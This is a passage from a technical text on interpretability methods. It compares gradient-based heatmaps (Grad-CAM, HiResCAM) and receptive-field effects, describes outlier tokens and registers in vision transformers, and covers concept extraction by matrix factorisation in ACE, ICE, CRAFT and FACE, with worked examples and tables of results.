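They also found that SAEs with more features scored higher, and concluded that wider SAEs separate concepts better. But a maximum over more features would tend to rise even if the extra ones contained only noise, just as a maximum over more tokens does. By the √(2 ln *n*) estimate, going from 4,000 to 65,000 features raises the maximum of pure noise from 4.1 to 4.7. The rescaling may change the size of this effect, so comparing the scores with those from the same number of randomly generated features would show how much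 of the improvement is real.

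## Heatmaps from feature maps, and what each cell refers to

A heatmap keeps the information about where in the image channels responded, which pooling over positions discards. It combines all the channels into one value per grid cell and lays the result over the image, so that a doctor, for example, can see which part of a scan raised the score for "tumour". The map can mislead if the formula for combining channels gives a high value to a cell that had no effect on the score, or if a cell's activations depend on parts of the image outside the square that the heatmap colours in.

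### CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, works for image networks with a particular ending. The network averages each channel over the *N* cells of the last feature map, and the logit for a class is a weighted sum of these averages. Let *A*ₖ(*p*) be the activation of channel *k* at cell *p*, and *w*ₖ the weight of that channel for the class. Leaving out the constant that most networks add,

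score = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*N*) Σₚ *A*ₖ(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σₚ (Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*)).

The second form adds up the same terms cell by cell. CAM displays the inner sum:

CAM(*p*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*).

The average of the map is therefore the score.

Many networks end differently and have no single weight per channel. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses gradients instead. Let *g*ₖ(*p*) be the gradient of the score with respect to *A*ₖ(*p*). Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the cells and uses the average as the channel's weight:

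Grad-CAM(*p*) = Σₖ *ḡ*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*), where *ḡ*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σₚ *g*ₖ(*p*).

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

HiResCAM(*p*) = Σₖ *g*ₖ(*p*)*A*ₖ(*p*).

The following example has one channel on a 2 by 2 grid of cells. The score is the sum of the four activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so the gradients are these weights.

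| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 4 × 2 = 8, and all of it comes from the top left cell. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both top cells a value of 2, although the top right cell has no effect on the score. HiResCAM gives 8 to the top left cell and 0 to the others, which matches each cell's contribution to the score.

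Now suppose the gradients are 3, −1, 0 and 0. The score is still 12 − 4 = 8. The average gradient is still 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map does not change. But the top right cell now lowers the class score, and HiResCAM gives it −4. Grad-CAM multiplies a whole channel by one number, so it can only keep the channel's pattern or reverse its sign everywhere.

The usual display steps also remove information from a HiResCAM map. Most software sets negative values to zero and divides the map by its maximum before enlarging it. In the second case, setting negative values to zero removes the −4 and leaves a cell with 12, which is more than the whole score of 8. After the division, a map for a score of 8 can look the same as one for a score of 0.08. A caption should give the score and say what happened to the negative values.

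Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, put a bound on the error that averaging causes. They arrange the gradients in a table *G* with one row per cell and one column per channel. A small change Δ*A* in the activations changes the score by about the sum of all the products of *G* and Δ*A*. If a heatmap uses a different table of weights *W*, its prediction of this change is off by at most

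‖*G* − *W*‖ × ‖Δ*A*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the first example, *G* is (2, 0, 0, 0) and Grad-CAM uses (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so ‖*G* − *W*‖ is about 1.73. Ignoring the gradients altogether would give 2, which is not much worse.

Their method approximates *G* by a few patterns, each a combination of cells and channels. They prove that the bound for the best single pattern is never larger than Grad-CAM's. HiResCAM uses *G* itself, so its bound is zero, and by this measure an approximation can only add error. The theorem is a good argument against averaging the gradients, but it doesn't favour the approximation over HiResCAM.

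### The proof for one fully connected layer

HiResCAM matches the score exactly if a single fully connected layer follows the last feature map. Such a layer has a separate weight for every channel at every cell. The proof by Draelos and Carin takes three steps:

1. The score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant: *s* = Σₚ Σₖ *w*ₖ(*p*)*A*ₖ(*p*) + *b*.
2. The gradient of *s* with respect to *A*ₖ(*p*) is therefore the weight *w*ₖ(*p*).
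3. Substituting this into the formula gives HiResCAM(*p*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*p*)*A*ₖ(*p*), which is exactly what cell *p* adds to the score.

The values in the map add up to *s* − *b*. Grad-CAM replaces each *w*ₖ(*p*) with its average over the cells, so the values in a Grad-CAM map are no longer the terms of that sum.

All three methods agree if the network averages each channel before the final layer, as CAM requires. The weight is then *w*ₖ/*N* at every cell, so averaging the weights across cells does not change them. The maps differ from CAM only by the factor 1/*N*, which disappears when the software rescales them. GoogLeNet, ResNets and DenseNets all end this way, so the choice of method matters for them only at earlier layers.

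Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer, with no averaging before it. On the ResNet, the distance between the Grad-CAM map and the cells' true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. This shows that Grad-CAM's error also occurs on real photographs. The experiment does not independently test HiResCAM, whose distance is zero by definition because the proof makes its map the reference.

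People often judged the less faithful maps to be more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps and collected five answers to each question. The workers chose the Grad-CAM map more often in 18 of the 20 classes. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% compared with 29.1% on the ResNet).

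Draelos and Carin argue that this overlap cannot measure whether an explanation is correct, because a network may recognise trains by their tracks. In their examples from chest scans, the network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, giving the impression that the network had relied on the wrong organ.

The guarantee has several limits:

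- It covers only the last convolutional layer, and only if one fully connected layer follows. With more layers, HiResCAM is a linear approximation. Suppose two cells have activations of 4 each and the score is ReLU(4 + 4 − 6) = 2. HiResCAM gives each cell 4, although removing either one lowers the score by only 2.
- It concerns the logit, not the probability. A cell that adds 8 to the logits of both "dog" and "wolf" has a high value on both maps but does not affect the choice between them. Subtracting one map from the other, before removing negative values, shows what does.
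- It says which cells of the feature map mattered, not which pixels.

### Heat where the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested heatmaps on a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They took VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, and removed its last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. They fixed at zero all weights from the lower nine rows of cells to the next layer and trained the network on ImageNet. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

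Each test image showed two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the invisible part. The researchers made 100 images by joining two photographs and another 100 with an image generator. For each heatmap, they divided the length (the square root of the summed squares) of its invisible part by the length of the whole map. The table shows these ratios, multiplied by 100, for the joined photographs.

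| Method | Heat in the invisible part |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 |

A uniform map, which carries no information, would score 49. Grad-CAM did better than that but still highlighted an animal that had no influence on the output. Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern in the activations without using the class, did slightly worse than a uniform map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that maps based on activations alone hardly change when the network's final weights are random.

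The error can occur without training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, for a simple network with one convolutional layer, random weights and more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the part that the network cannot use.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients. Score-CAM measures how the class score changes when a channel's activations mask the image, and Ablation-CAM removes the channel and measures the drop in the score. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews such methods and finds that they often do better than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion tests, though they are slower because they run the network many times. But they still give each channel one weight for the whole image, and a better estimate of that weight does not help if the right weight differs from cell to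 cell. This explains why they also failed the test with the invisible part.

A more recent test used images in which the relevant pixels are known, so the usual measures of heatmap quality could be checked against them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes had the same kinds of background, so only the shape distinguished them, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy.

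Average Drop, a common measure, agreed least with the truth. It multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map of all ones gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged. A map with 0.5 almost everywhere scored about as well as real heatmaps, presumably because a darker picture is still recognisable. Earlier claims that one variant of Grad-CAM beats another are therefore weak if they rest on Average Drop. This comparison did not include HiResCAM, so the evidence for it is still mainly the proof and the test with the invisible part.

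### Receptive fields

Even an exact score for a cell doesn't show which pixels the cell refers to. A cell's receptive field, the set of all pixels that can influence its activations, grows with every layer. If neighbouring cells are *d* pixels apart in the image, a convolution that combines *k* by *k* cells widens the field by (*k* − 1) × *d* pixels. In VGG16, each convolution combines 3 by 3 cells, and pooling between blocks of layers doubles *d*.

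| End of block | Grid | Square per cell (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 × 1 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 × 2 | 14 × 14 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 40 × 40 |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 92 × 92 |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 196 × 196 |

A heatmap of the last block colours a 16 by 16 pixel square for each cell, but the cell can depend on an area 150 times as large. For cells near the edge of the image, part of this area lies outside the image.

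The square is still a reasonable first guess, because central pixels influence a cell through more paths than outer ones do. If two successive convolutions each add up three neighbouring values on a line, the result depends on five inputs, counted 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. More layers concentrate the influence further in the middle. But training can change this, and the heatmap does not show whether a particular cell responded to something at the edge of its field.

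Receptive fields also explain why HiResCAM made the opposite mistake in the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The lowest usable row of cells is centred on pixel row 72, and its receptive field extends 98 pixels further down, to row 170. The network therefore cannot use the bottom 24% of the image, but the enlarged HiResCAM map was blank from row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. A reader of the map would conclude that rows 89 to 170 had no effect, although they could influence the score through the cells above them. The test did not measure the strength of this influence.

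### Enlarging a coarse map

Most networks have a final grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the image. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, places each value at the centre of its cell and blends neighbouring values in between. Suppose a 7-by-7 grid is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and one cell has the value 1 while all the others have 0. That cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, but its heat spreads over about 64 by 64 and is still 0.5 at the border with the next cell.

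The width of this blur depends only on the grid, not on the receptive field, although the blur can look like one. Two networks with the same grid but very different receptive fields therefore produce equally smooth maps. Showing the cells as plain squares looks cruder but avoids suggesting detail that the method never computed.

Small objects are the hardest case. A tumour that covers 3% of a scan takes up about 1.5 cells of a 7-by-7 grid and 6 cells of a 14-by-14 grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that no formula can show detail finer than one cell, and suggest adding maps from earlier layers when the object covers fewer than about four cells. They tested this with the pointing game, which measures how often the hottest point of the map falls on the object. Combining layers raised this rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest. On brain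 scans, their complete method hit the tumour 71% more often than HiResCAM.

Domeniconi and colleagues instead combine layers by multiplying a sharp but noisy map from an early layer by a coarse one from a late layer. Both approaches gain resolution by using layers for which the HiResCAM proof does not hold. The pointing game also scores a map on its agreement with a person's outline, so the improvement on brain scans shows better localisation but not necessarily greater faithfulness.

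### Patches that prototype networks show as evidence

Prototype networks build this step from cell to image into their explanations. The best known, ProtoPNet (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples. Each prototype is a vector taken from one cell of a training image. The network compares it with every cell of a new image, keeps the highest similarity and adds up the results for each species. To explain a decision, it shows a patch of the new image next to the matching patch of the training image, such as two similar beaks.

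ProtoPNet compares feature-map cells, then shows the result on the image by enlarging the grid of similarities to the image's size and cutting out a rectangle around the highest 5% of values. The cell's receptive field can be much larger than this rectangle, so the similarity may partly come from a wing or a branch outside it.

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested these patches in 2023 for ProtoPNet and the related network ProtoTree. They found that the patches did not correctly identify the areas that produced the similarity, and that other attribution methods gave more faithful patches. In 2024, Sacha and colleagues published a benchmark that changes the image outside the displayed patch and measures how the prototype's response changes. If the response depended only on the patch, it would stay the same. The classification depends on the similarities, so the explanation is exact in terms of cells,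 as with HiResCAM, but the image patch shown for each cell is unreliable.

### Patch tokens that store information about the whole image

In a vision transformer, a token's receptive field can cover the whole image from the first layer, rather than growing gradually with depth, because attention can bring information from every patch to every other patch. Each token starts as a description of its own patch, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that later layers preserve this description.

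In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens that had largely lost the information about their own patches. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appeared mostly in uniform areas of the background, such as sky, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours show. Darcet and colleagues trained simple probes on single tokens to find out what information the tokens contain.

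| Task for the probe | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Name the patch's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Name the image's ImageNet class | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| Name the type of aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

An outlier in a patch of empty sky therefore contains little information about the sky but a lot about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. A heatmap that highlights this patch seems to show that the network relied on the sky.

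Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that the location can be arbitrary. In one OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer appeared to produce the outliers. The researchers moved the outliers to patches of their choice, even into the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' high activations to those patches and setting the neurons to zero elsewhere. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the information in these tokens, though not at that place in the image.

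*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) replicated the original paper's main results for the largest DINOv2 and also found outliers in several small models. Other designs behaved differently. In PVT, which reduces its grid in stages, a probe could identify the position of every outlier token correctly, and outliers were worse than ordinary tokens for predicting the image's class. The replication also distinguishes maps of the class token's attention from maps of vector lengths, which the original paper treated as one kind of heatmap. In a mid-sized DINOv2, a patch stood out on the attention map but not on the map of vector lengths, so a bright spot on an attention map does not prove that there is an outlier.

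### Registers and their limits

Darcet and colleagues gave the network somewhere else to keep this information by training it with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch. The outliers disappeared. On one set of photographs, an algorithm that finds objects from patch tokens improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, though with OpenCLIP its score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Jiang and colleagues achieved a similar effect without retraining by moving the outliers to an added token. Registers have since become common. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between several images.

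Registers, like the class token, do not appear on a heatmap of the patches. The map looks cleaner partly because it no longer includes information that was previously stored in the wrong patches.

Removing the outliers also does not guarantee that the heatmap highlights the object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) made a simple heatmap by scoring each patch on the cosine similarity between its token and the class token. The highest-scoring patch lay inside a box around the object in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers and 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet.

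A low score alone does not prove the map wrong, because the network might really rely on the background. But Shi and colleagues also removed patches from the input image. Removing the highest-scoring half raised accuracy slightly, while removing the lowest-scoring 70% cut it by up to 60%. The map therefore ranked the patches in almost the reverse order of how much the network needed them.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced part of the cause to the class token. In a 24-layer DINOv2, the patches that later became outliers first paid unusually high attention to the class token, with that attention reaching 0.40 in layer 15. Their vectors grew sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. So the patches copied information about the whole image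 before they became outliers.

To test whether the copying caused the growth, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention a patch could pay to the class token.

| Highest attention allowed | Length of outlier vectors | Length of other background vectors |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 |

Completely blocking this attention shortened the outliers by 76%, and the class token's attention to them fell by about 60%. The steady decline is good evidence that copying from the class token contributes to the outliers. Copying cannot be the only cause, because the outlier vectors were still more than twice as long as those of other patches.

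Ma and colleagues also give a simplified model of why repeated copying matters. The model has only attention and the residual stream, and the class token's vector keeps its direction. Let ρ be the largest distance between any patch vector and the class vector, divided by the length of the class vector. If every patch gives the class token at least a share ε of its attention, each layer reduces ρ to at most (1 − ε/2)ρ. With ε = 0.4, ρ falls to at most 11% of its original value after ten layers. All patch vectors become similar to the class vector in this model, so it does not explain why only a few do in a real network.

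### How far back neurons in a language model depend

Text has the same problem, because a token's activations can depend on everything before it. Researchers often interpret a neuron by highlighting the tokens at which it is most active. This suggests that the neuron responds to those words, when it may be responding to earlier text.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far back this dependence reaches in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. For 128 random neurons in each layer, they found the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, in texts of 128 tokens. They then attributed the neuron's activation to the input tokens by multiplying each token's vector by the gradient, and computed the share from the eight preceding tokens. These eight tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, an increasing share came from tokens further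 back.

The measurement leaves out the special token at the start of the text, which received most of the attribution in later layers, so the shares describe only the attribution to the other tokens. The attribution method also ignores how earlier tokens affect the attention weights, and may therefore miss some of the neurons' dependence on those tokens. Texts of 128 tokens cannot show how far back the neurons' dependence reaches in a long document.

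A neuron can also affect predictions at distant token positions. For each predicted token, Arora and colleagues found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the prediction. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. A highlighted token therefore marks where the neuron was active, but the neuron's information may have come from, and been used at, other positions.

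### Running each crop through the network alone

Cutting an image into pieces and running each piece through the network separately shows for certain which region each activation comes from. Activations computed from a crop cannot depend on pixels outside it, whatever the receptive field or attention pattern. CRAFT, for example, learns its concepts from crops. Cropping works with any network, but a 7-by-7 grid takes 49 runs instead of one.

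The main drawback of cropping is that it removes the context. A grey curve may be recognisable as an elephant's trunk only next to the rest of the elephant. The crops are also unusual inputs. If the network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32 by 32 crop has to be enlarged to seven times its width and height, which turns fine fur into thick stripes. Leaving the crop in its place and covering the rest of the image keeps the scale, but the result may then depend on what is used to cover it.

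Small patches are often enough to identify the main object in a photograph, even without the surrounding context. BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, classify an image by adding up evidence from patches that the network processes independently. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet class among its first five guesses for 87.6% of images, compared with 90.4% for the unrestricted VGG16 in the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

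Shi and colleagues found a larger cost in a small vision transformer when they restricted attention to windows of neighbouring patches.

| Layers with restricted attention | Accuracy | Highest-scoring patch on the object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| Four | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Restricting every layer made the map more accurate by almost 10 percentage points but lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 8. These networks had learned to work with little context, so an ordinary network given isolated crops would probably lose more accuracy.

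A crop shows what the network can detect in that piece of the image alone, while a cell of the full feature map shows what the network computed at that position with everything else in view. Comparing the two can be more informative than using either alone. If a "trunk" channel has an activation of 5 in the full image and 4 in the crop, the crop contains most of the evidence. If the activation falls to 0.5 in the crop, the cell's response depended on its surroundings or on the original scale, and a heatmap that highlights only that square would be misleading.

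## Grouping channels and positions by matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation summarises a feature map as a small number of groups. Each group consists of a set of channels that tend to be active at the same positions and a map of where they are active. The summary therefore keeps information about which channels responded as well as where, while a heatmap shows only where the network responded.

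### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Write the feature map as a table *A* with one row per position and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *UW*

*W* has *r* rows, one per group, and each row is a pattern of channel activations. *U* gives the amount of each pattern at each position. The user chooses *r*, and an algorithm updates *U* and *W* in turn to reduce the squared error ‖*A* − *UW*‖².

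Suppose a layer has four positions and three channels, and the channels respond to ears, fur and snouts. Two patterns reproduce the layer's activations exactly: an ear with some fur, (2, 1, 0), and a snout with some fur, (0, 1, 3).

| Position | Activations | Amount of (2, 1, 0) | Amount of (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
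| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The fur channel belongs to both groups, and the fourth position contains both patterns. No values are negative, so patterns add together and cannot cancel each other out.

At this size, the factors hold more numbers (8 + 6 = 14) than the feature map itself (12). Factorisation saves space on larger feature maps. For the GoogLeNet layer with 196 positions and 528 channels, each group needs 196 + 528 = 724 numbers, so six groups need 4,344 instead of 103,488. A reader can view the six groups as heatmaps, each with a list of its strongest channels.

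### Clustering and principal components

Clustering assigns each position to exactly one group and replaces its activations with the group's average. The best two-cluster grouping under k-means, the most common method, puts positions 1 and 2 in one cluster and positions 3 and 4 in the other. The averages are (3, 1.5, 0) and (1, 1.5, 3). Positions 3 and 4 now have the same description, although only position 4 contains an ear.

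Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row and then finds the directions in which the rows vary most. Two components reproduce the example exactly, as they do with NMF, but the first is roughly (0.68, 0.10, −0.72), which measures how much more ear than snout a position contains. This describes the differences between positions efficiently, but no position can have a negative snout activation after a ReLU, so the direction does not correspond to anything the layer could detect by itself.

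### Neuron groups for a single image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies NMF to one image at a time and calls the results neuron groups. The researchers report that these groups seemed more independent and meaningful than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, though they did not measure this. They also report that NMF groups describe the activations less efficiently.

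The same procedure can group gradients or attributions, in which case the groups reflect how channels affect the output rather than how active they are. Suppose the gradient of a logit in the example is (1, 1, 0) at every position, so the snout channel has no effect on that logit.

| Factorised values | Patterns needed | What the groups describe |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) | What the layer detected |
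| Gradients | (1, 1, 0) | What would change the logit |
| Attributions | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | What contributed to the logit |

The gradients need only one group, which is equally strong at every position. In the attributions, only the fur part of the snout pattern remains. Real gradients and attributions include negative values, which plain NMF cannot represent, so a researcher must first separate the positive and negative parts or use a method that allows both.

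Groups from different layers may not fit together. To make them compatible, the article splits each activation in the earlier layer among the later layer's groups, in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups is split into 4 and 2. Factorising the resulting larger table favours earlier groups that each affect mainly one later group. According to the article, better methods will probably replace this one.

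### Concepts shared by many images

To find patterns that recur across a class, such as the wheels of police vans, researchers group activations from many images at once. They usually call the resulting groups concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which uses clustering:

1. Take about 50 images of a class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures.
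2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Cluster the activations with k-means and discard segments far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Score each cluster with TCAV, the share of the class's images whose class score rises when their activations move slightly towards the concept.

TCAV counts how often a concept raises the class score, regardless of the amount, so a concept that raises it only slightly for every image gets a perfect TCAV score.

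ACE's concepts were easy to recognise. Thirty people picked out the odd segment from six in 99% of cases, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Removing the five highest-ranked concepts caused errors on more than 80% of the images the network had classified correctly. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

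ACE cannot reconstruct the network's activations from its concepts, so nobody can measure how much the discarded segments mattered. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced the clustering with NMF. Their method, ICE, stacks the positions of all the images into one table and learns a single set of patterns for the class. A new image gets its own amounts *U*, but the patterns *W* stay fixed.

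If the network averages the last feature map over its positions and applies one linear layer, ICE divides the logit exactly:

logit = Σ (average amount of pattern *i*) × (weight of pattern *i*) + leftover + constant

The leftover is the contribution of whatever the patterns do not reconstruct. In the ear and snout example, with channel weights of (1, 1, 0), the two patterns have weights of 3 and 1. Their average amounts are 1 and 0.5, so they contribute 3 and 0.5 to the logit, and nothing is left over.

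Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, clustering and PCA in two ways. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, with NMF close behind and clustering last. They then showed 157 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples the concept belonged to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
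| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The most accurate reconstruction was therefore the hardest to understand. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three rows, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The main reason to prefer NMF to clustering is that it preserves more of the network's behaviour and is at least as readable.

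### Crops, sub-concepts and Sobol scores in CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to image crops. It selects images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not that class is correct, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It cuts random crops from these images, enlarges each one, averages its activations over positions and factorises the table of crops by channels. Cropping avoids the blank filler that surrounds ACE's segments, and many networks are trained with crops.

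ICE's formula gives every position its own row and ignores where the row came from. It therefore does not support the claim, also made by Fel and colleagues, that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. The methods differ more clearly in what a row describes, which is a visible piece of an image in CRAFT and a cell with a receptive field whose extent is uncertain in ICE.

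A late layer may merge several things into one concept because the classifier no longer needs to distinguish them. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In tests, people found the odd crop out slightly more often for the sub-concepts than for the original concepts. The success rate rose from 61% to 67% for 37 non-experts and from 70% to 75% for 36 experts, but the difference for experts could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18).

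To rank the concepts, CRAFT weakens them at random and watches the output. It multiplies the amount of each concept *i* by a random number *M*ᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output *Y*. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

*S*ᵢ = average of Var(*Y* when only *M*ᵢ varies) / Var(*Y*).

In the example, *Y* = 3*M*₁ + 0.5*M*₂, apart from a constant. The variance grows with the square of each contribution, so the Sobol indices are 9/9.25 ≈ 0.97 and 0.25/9.25 ≈ 0.03. The first pattern contributes six times as much as the second but has an index 36 times as large. A bar chart of Sobol indices therefore makes a decision seem to depend on fewer concepts than it does.

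The index includes interactions between concepts. If the output is *M*₁ × *M*₂, so that both concepts are necessary, each gets 4/7 ≈ 0.57. The two add up to more than 1 because each includes the full joint effect, which Shapley values would divide between the concepts. The index also ignores direction, so a concept that lowers the class score ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. Sobol indices still ranked concepts better than TCAV did on deletion and insertion tests that used concepts instead of pixels.

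CRAFT can also show where a concept occurs in an image by applying a heatmap method such as Grad-CAM to the concept's amount instead of a class score. In one example, a network labelled an image of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed only which parts of the image supported the label, while CRAFT's two main concepts resembled dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling snow.

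Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict what a network will do with new images. The table gives the accuracy of people who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of people who saw none, so 1 means no benefit.

| Task | Grad-CAM | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

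CRAFT's explanations were very helpful for exposing a simple bias and slightly helpful on the leaf task. On the fox task, which represented complex failures, people did worse with the explanations than without them. Seeing what a network detects may not be enough when its mistakes depend on subtle combinations.

CRAFT, ICE and ACE each find a set of directions, then score them. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) describes the first stage as dictionary learning and the second as attribution applied to concepts instead of pixels. It helps to test the two stages separately, because a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

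### Matching the network's predictions

NMF ignores the network's predictions, which is how CRAFT's reconstructions of train images could keep only 40% accuracy. FACE, which Bhusal and colleagues published in October 2025, therefore adds the network's predictions to the objective:

½‖*A* − *UW*‖² + λ × KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here *p* holds the class probabilities for the original activations and *q* those for the rebuilt ones. KL is the KL divergence between them, and λ sets how much the predictions count. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probabilities:

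Σ|*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ| ≤ √(2 × KL(*p* ‖ *q*))

The table gives results for ResNet-34 with 25 concepts per class. The deletion score here is the area above the accuracy curve, so higher values are better for both deletion and insertion.

| Images | Method | Squared error | KL | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
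| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA (faces) | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA (faces) | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| CelebA (faces) | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE had the lowest KL divergence and the best insertion and deletion scores on all three datasets, while ICE always had the smallest squared error. FACE's guarantee is weak on ImageNet, where its KL of 0.220 still allows the probabilities to change by a total of 0.66, out of a possible 2. The same inequality holds for any reconstruction, and CRAFT's KL of 0.240 gives a limit of 0.69.

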